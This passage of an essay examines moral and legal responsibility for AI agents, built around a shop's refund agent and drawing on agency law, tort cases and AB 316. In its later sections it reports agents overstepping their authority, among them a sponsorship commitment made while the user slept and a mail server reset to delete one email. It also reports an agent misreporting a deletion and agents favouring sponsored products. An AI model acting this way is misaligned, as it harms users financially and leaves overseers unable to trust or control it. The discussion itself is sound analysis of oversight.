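Veluwenkamp's other criticism is that, under some moral theories, tracking can't help to identify who is to blame. Classical utilitarianism, for example, holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. The crack in the lid is then as much a reason for the developer to want the refund paid as it is for the manager, so an agent that responds to the crack tracks everyone's reasons.

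A defender of the account could reject agent-neutral theories, but many philosophers hold them. She could also return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons. This makes the tests simpler for the shop, which can check the agent's conduct separately from the staff's understanding.

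### How much responsiveness is enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure for how responsive a system must be, and they expect the requirement to vary with the setting. A care robot should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop should.

The standard for people may be too low for machines. As Veluwenkamp summarises Fischer and Ravizza, a responsible person's mechanism must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but need only lead her to act on them in some. This is sensible for assigning blame, because someone who can sometimes resist a temptation is responsible when she gives in. But an agent that recognises most forged receipts and refuses only one in ten might also meet this standard, even though it would be unsuitable for a shop.

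It also matters what the threshold applies to. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that is right about 95 per cent of single images. If it has to judge an object from 30 images, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.785$$

or 78.5 per cent. A refund case with many messages and documents likewise gives an agent many chances to miss a reason, so the shop should set its threshold for whole cases.

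### Whether general knowledge of a model is enough

The tracing condition concerns the system's capabilities and possible effects, and people can learn a good deal about those. It does not require anyone to understand why the model produced each output. Nobody at the shop can do that, and no agent built on a language model would meet such a requirement.

In an example from Stadelmann and colleagues, someone told a language model that a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", could not operate on his son, and asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Its training data contained many versions of a well-known riddle in which that is the right answer. A person who knows how models learn can expect mistakes where an unusual case closely resembles a common one. The manager could therefore test complaints in which the box was crushed but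 the kettle is fine.

This seems enough to make her responsible for deploying the agent. The drunk driver couldn't predict which car he would hit, but he knew what kind of risk he was taking. Matthias is right that a failure rate doesn't explain why one particular customer lost her claim, but the manager can use it to justify accepting the risk, and she can answer for that decision. Matthias partly allows for this, since he thinks a manufacturer may be to blame for selling learning elevators without proper warnings.

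But the manager has to know about the kinds of error that matter. If she knows only that 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, she doesn't know whether the errors affect customers at random or mostly people who write poor English. Her ignorance is no excuse if she could have found out by sorting last month's refusals, because she was in a position to understand the problem. She may have an excuse if the tendency appeared only after an update she wasn't told about.

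### Practical versions for developers and deployers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) translates the two conditions into four properties that a development team can work towards. The team should specify the morally relevant circumstances in which the system may operate, and keep it within them. People and the AI should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

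The refund agent could fail on the third property even if it met the other three. The shop's clerk would have more responsibility than control if the shop blamed her for every bad refund but expected her to approve 400 a day.

In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu starts from how organisations delegate work. An agent often runs in the background while its user does something else, so Mateescu asks whether the relationship between user and agent is legitimate, as well as whether the agent works properly. He proposes five conditions. The user must have authorised the agent and be able to withdraw that authority. The agent's powers need clear limits. The user must be able to reconstruct what it did and why, and to interrupt, revise or refuse its actions. Finally, delegation must not erode the skills the user needs for supervision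 and judgment.

The last of these conditions can lapse even if the agent stays the same, so a single test of tracing is not enough. A manager who leaves complaints to the agent loses practice at settling them, just as an approving clerk does, and her successor may never have settled one.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either nobody is to blame or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Harm without blame is not new. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

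Hindriks and Veluwenkamp consider the risk a machine poses the real problem. In their view, a machine that acts by itself has causal control over what it does, and that control should be close enough to guidance control to keep the risk morally acceptable. If it isn't, there is a control gap. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same term more narrowly, for cases where a driver has stopped steering towards his own goals and the car doesn't pursue them for him.

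Looking for a control gap has an advantage over asking whom to blame, because an operator can do it before anyone is harmed. The matched receipts, for example, would reveal a gap. But somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and that may depend on who bears them. The manager can reasonably accept an agent that pays one forged receipt in ten, because the shop loses its own money, at most 100 euros at a time. If the agent turns down one honest customer in ten, the manager can't accept that on the customers' behalf, because they bear the loss.

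## The legal test: who kept the right to control

Suppose the refund agent tells the customer to boil water in her cracked kettle and film the leak, and the water scalds her hand. She will want compensation whether or not anyone is morally responsible. Courts have long dealt with harm that one person does while working for another, and their tests of control don't require anyone to have predicted what the worker would do. But they decide who could have prevented the injury separately from who has to pay for it, and these can be different parties.

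### The right to control

In US agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal. Under the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, the relationship arises when the principal indicates that the agent shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees (quoted in Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). Software can't give legal consent, so the refund agent is not an agent in this sense, but the definition is still a useful guide to what control an operator has kept.

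The principal needs a right to control the agent, but she doesn't have to use it. According to the Restatement, she must be able throughout the relationship to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. An employer who never telephones her travelling salesman is still his principal if she keeps that right.

The shop can assess the refund agent's performance if it can read the complaints, tool calls and payments. If it rents the agent from a software firm that reports only a monthly total, the shop may learn that the agent paid out 8,000 euros, but not whether the kettles were damaged.

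The shop can give instructions by changing the system prompt. The model may not follow them, but an employer keeps the right to instruct a clerk who disobeys. The shop can also end the relationship by halting the agent and revoking its payment credentials, if the shop's contract with the software firm allows it.

A shop with these powers has kept the right to control, even if its clerk approves 400 refunds a day and catches only 5 per cent of the harmful ones. This right shows on whose behalf the agent works, but not whether anyone would have stopped a particular mistake.

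### Rules for people who use their own judgment

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) explains that agency law arose because people couldn't attend to every legal decision themselves. A merchant who sent someone to buy cloth in another city could not list every offer the buyer might receive. The law therefore lets a human agent use discretion. As long as the agent stays within his authority, the principal bears the consequences of his decisions, including mistakes and choices she would have made differently.

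An agent's authority can extend beyond the principal's exact words. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells her agent to send a document overnight for up to $100 but doesn't name a delivery company. The agent may choose one, because he can reasonably understand that choice as part of the task. If he spends $150 and this exceeds his authority, he has to pay the extra $50 himself.

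A clerk who pays a 150-euro refund when the limit is 100 might likewise owe the shop 50 euros. The refund agent owns nothing, so if the harness let such a payment through, the shop would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from someone else.

### Means and methods

An employer is generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for harm caused by the contractor's methods. To distinguish employees from contractors, courts ask who controls the means and methods of the work.

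The test depends on who has the right to decide how to do the work. A clerk looks like an employee if the shop tells her which photographs to request and in what order to check them. An outside firm looks like a contractor if the shop pays it for each complaint settled and lets it choose the procedure. In both cases, the parties can agree on who has that right before the work starts, even though the shop can't predict every decision.

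A system prompt that prescribes every step makes the refund agent look like an employee, while the instruction "settle complaints fairly" makes it look like a contractor, even though the model and tools are the same. The contractor analogy is incomplete, because a human contractor can be held responsible for his own methods and software can't.

### When a hirer keeps some control

Under section 414 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, hirers who keep control over part of a contractor's work owe others reasonable care in how they use that control. California's courts limit this rule when the injured person works for the contractor, as Cuéllar (2021) explained for the state's Supreme Court in *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated*.

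In 2013, Qualcomm hired a company called TransPower to inspect electrical equipment. Qualcomm's staff cut the power to one circuit and made sure TransPower's president knew which others were live. After they left, he had an employee remove the cover from a live circuit so he could photograph it, and told nobody that the circuit was live. Martin Sandoval, a parts specialist helping with the inspection, set off an electrical flash with his metal tape measure and suffered third-degree burns to about a third of his body. A jury attributed 46 per cent of the fault to Qualcomm, 45 per cent to TransPower and 9 per cent to Sandoval. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Qualcomm because the company had owed Sandoval no duty at the time.

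The court applied a test from *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002), under which a contractor's worker must prove three things. First, the hirer retained control, meaning enough authority over how the contractor does the work to limit the contractor's freedom. Second, the hirer actually exercised that control, for example by giving directions. Third, the hirer's exercise of control affirmatively contributed to the injury, either by inducing the contractor's harmful conduct or independently of it.

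Holding a right to control the work is enough for retained control, but a general right to inspect the work, stop it or suggest changes is not. A stop button on its own therefore wouldn't count as retained control, although it is a control point in the ISO/IEC specification. Missing an opportunity to prevent harm is not an affirmative contribution. In *Hooker*, the hirer could have stopped a contractor from letting traffic cross an overpass, but merely permitted it. In another case, Wal-Mart's request that a contractor use faulty equipment did count as an affirmative contribution.

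The table applies the three concepts, by analogy, to a shop that hires a software firm to run the refund agent.

| What the shop does | Retained control | Actual exercise | Affirmative contribution to the scald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop the agent, but doesn't | No | No | No |
| May dictate how the agent examines kettles, but never does | Yes | No | No |
| Dictates only how the agent examines photographs; the firm adds the request for a film | Yes | Yes | No |
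| Orders the firm to have the agent request a film of the leak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Qualcomm might have prevented the accident by leaving an employee in the room. But as Cuéllar wrote, "ability to prevent an injury is not the only important consideration". Contractors usually know more than the companies that hire them about doing their work safely. And because California's workers' compensation system pays injured workers while protecting their employer from lawsuits, the court thought it unfair to make the hirer pay for the contractor's negligence.

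These reasons don't apply to the scalded customer, who doesn't work for the software firm. Courts have been more willing to let outsiders recover from a hirer, partly because the contractor may have no money and partly because the hirer benefits from the work. Cuéllar left open the possibility that retained control alone creates a duty to outsiders. The shop could therefore owe the customer a duty that it would not owe the firm's employees, even though its powers over the agent are the same in both cases.

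A hirer that withholds information can also remain responsible for safety. In California, a landowner who doesn't disclose a concealed hazard still owes the contractor's workers a duty regarding that hazard. By analogy, a shop that knew the kettle's lid could shatter in steam but didn't tell the software firm could hardly claim that responsibility for safety had passed to the firm.

### Finding where the plan went wrong

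*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) adapts these doctrines to AI agents. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, in which they fit their plans into one another's and adjust as they go. Yao uses the account to find the point at which an agent left its assigned task, without claiming that AI agents really share plans with people. The paper distinguishes three kinds of interaction.

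In pure tool use, such as using a calculator, a person controls each step, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. In collaborative planning, the person may set a goal and leave the steps to the agent, which Yao compares to hiring a contractor. The agent may instead give advice that the person acts on. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would divide the fault in such cases by asking whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and sources, and whether the professional checked them.

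In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to a "frolic", in which an employee abandons his work for his own purposes and his employer stops being liable for what he does. The user would likewise not be liable for drift, but the developer would be, under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

A court would classify the particular step that caused the harm by asking four questions about the agent's log:

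1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without confirmation?

Yao applies this to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

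The agent was still pursuing the goal he had set, since sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into a conference, but it chose a means he had not authorised. This is therefore collaborative planning, not drift. The third answer depends on what permissions he had granted. The fourth is yes if the software never asked him to confirm the commitment. Under the contractor test, a general request for access doesn't make him responsible for a five-figure promise. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable for allowing such promises without a spending cap or confirmation. If he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make contracts, he might share the fault.

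Heyneman could have prevented the loss by withholding that authority, and the developer could have prevented it by adding a confirmation step. Yao allocates fault between them but doesn't settle whether the organisers could have enforced the agreement, which is a question of contract law.

The request to film the leaking kettle would also be collaborative planning, since it is a means of settling the complaint. But unlike Heyneman, the shop deployed the agent to deal with other people, so it could be liable for omitting a safeguard. If the agent instead published an attack on the customer that had no recorded connection to her complaint, that would count as drift.

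Yao's argument is weakest where it moves liability from the contractor to the developer. A human contractor who chooses a harmful method is liable for the harm. Yao instead places liability on whoever gave the agent its unrestricted powers, by analogy with someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools. This may be good policy, but the control test doesn't require it. Users might also reduce their liability by giving vaguer instructions, as they might when liability depends on autonomy level. Yao partly guards against this by shifting fault back to a user who knowingly relaxes the controls.

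The logs may also be incomplete, and the company most likely to be liable often keeps them. Yao therefore proposes that courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective, and that developers record prompts, approvals and tool calls in a form that reveals tampering. Yao also proposes that developers require confirmation of high-risk actions, show how certain the agent's advice is, and check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. Yao concedes that users who are asked to confirm too often may approve actions without checking them, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

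### Whether software can fill an agent's role

Cheong and colleagues object to treating an AI agent as a legal agent at all. Agency law assumes a principal and an agent, but a model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The user can't see or change most of what the others contribute. Even if she writes every instruction in the conversation, she doesn't have all the control that the law attributes to a principal.

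An AI agent also can't reliably fulfil an agent's legal duties, which include loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted names from memory, but they were still in its context. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. The threat of liability can't deter software from such conduct as it could a human agent, because software has no money, reputation or liberty to lose.

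*Respondeat superior* also doesn't transfer easily to the companies behind an AI agent. Under this doctrine, an employer's liability depends on whether the employee acted within the scope of the job. Courts have developed this test around human failings that a model doesn't have, such as drunkenness, tiredness and distraction by private business. For example, drunkenness during working hours can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a lorry driver's.

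This is a strong argument against making the refund agent answerable for its own mistakes, but a weaker one against using agency law to examine the people around it. Kolt uses the law this way to identify problems. In one example, a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has to decide whether the agent may use any website, what it must report, and whether it may delegate work. Agency law has long dealt with such questions, but Kolt doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret.

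In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat the law as a list of harms to avoid and look to computer science for ways to avoid them. AI agents do much of their work through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests. Limits built into APIs, like the shop's refund limit, keep an agent within its authority without relying on deterrence.

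Riedl and Desai find that computer science gives less attention to loyalty. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the budget, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The shop could have a similar problem if it paid the software firm for every complaint closed, since the firm would then profit from an agent that refunds too readily. A payment limit wouldn't reveal this, so the shop needs to know who pays the firm and for what.

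These more limited uses of agency law avoid the problem of duties that software can't owe, but they don't settle who pays when control is divided. Cheong and colleagues suggest giving each company in the supply chain its own duties, with strict liability for some harms. They would also shift the burden of proof to a defendant who holds the relevant evidence. They think liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. The party who pays would then more often be the one who could have prevented the harm, although a court would still have to decide who was best placed.

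### What a trading program's owner knew

Some rules depend on what a party knew, and these are difficult to apply when a program makes the contract. In the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a program traded for the company B2C2 on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. It traded Bitcoin and Ether at unprecedented exchange rates, and Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's agreement. A majority of four judges upheld a ruling that Quoine was liable for reversing them, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

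Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. B2C2's program didn't know anything in the ordinary sense, so the court looked to the knowledge of its programmer, Mr Boonen. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that a program of this kind generally does only what its programmer has set it to do.

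The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he had tried to exploit that mistake. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes that his knowledge was relevant from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. So a programmer who later learned of a mistake but let the program keep running could not rely on his earlier ignorance.

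The court found that Boonen had no actual knowledge of a mistake. It also held that the supposed mistake concerned how the platform worked, not a term of the contract. Asia Law Network adds that it was up to Quoine's programmer to set limits that would block trades at such rates. Quoine could have prevented the trades, and it bore the loss.

The judgment dealt with deterministic programs, while *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* deals with non-deterministic ones. Suppose the customer has an AI agent that negotiates with the shop's. The order database has switched from euros to cents, so the shop's agent offers 4,000 euros for a 40-euro kettle. The customer's agent accepts while she is asleep. The harness blocks the payment, but she claims that the promise binds the shop.

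To escape the contract for unilateral mistake, the shop would have to show that her side knew of the error. She hadn't read the offer, and her agent's developer didn't know about the kettle. A court might ask what she had told the agent to do, or whether its log showed it noting that the offer looked wrong. The log could be misleading, though, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The Court of Appeal didn't have to choose among these possibilities.

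Making the language model deterministic wouldn't resolve this. The court looked to the programmer because he had chosen the rules that produced the trade, and nobody chose such rules for the model.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

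The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such an argument, but gives a Canadian example of one who tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

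Business groups feared that the bill might also keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system worked. Legislators later added a provision that protects other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the scalded customer sued in California, the shop's possible arguments would fare as follows:

| The shop's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
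| The agent decided this by itself, so the shop isn't liable | No |
| She scalded herself before she read the agent's message | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected such advice after 3,000 clean trials | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The software firm had removed a safety check without telling the shop | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |

The customer would still have to prove every element of her claim. For negligence, she would need to show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. The agent's bad advice alone doesn't prove that the shop was careless. She might prove this by showing that the shop never tested how the agent responds to dangerous products, or that it ignored earlier complaints about similar advice.

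A defendant could partly revive the defence of autonomy by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, because the statute doesn't specify how precisely the defendant must have foreseen it. Almost no one could foresee the exact sentence the agent wrote. But Yao cites Lior's argument that courts can ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, and a shop can foresee that a language model will sometimes give unsafe advice about a damaged appliance.

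The customer can then use the shop's own powers as evidence. If the shop could have had the harness send every complaint about a damaged electrical appliance to a clerk, the customer can argue that a careful shop would have done so. The shop can reply that this would have sent most of its complaints back to staff. The court would have to weigh that extra work against the risk of injury, and the shop's ability to prevent the scald wouldn't be enough to decide the case.
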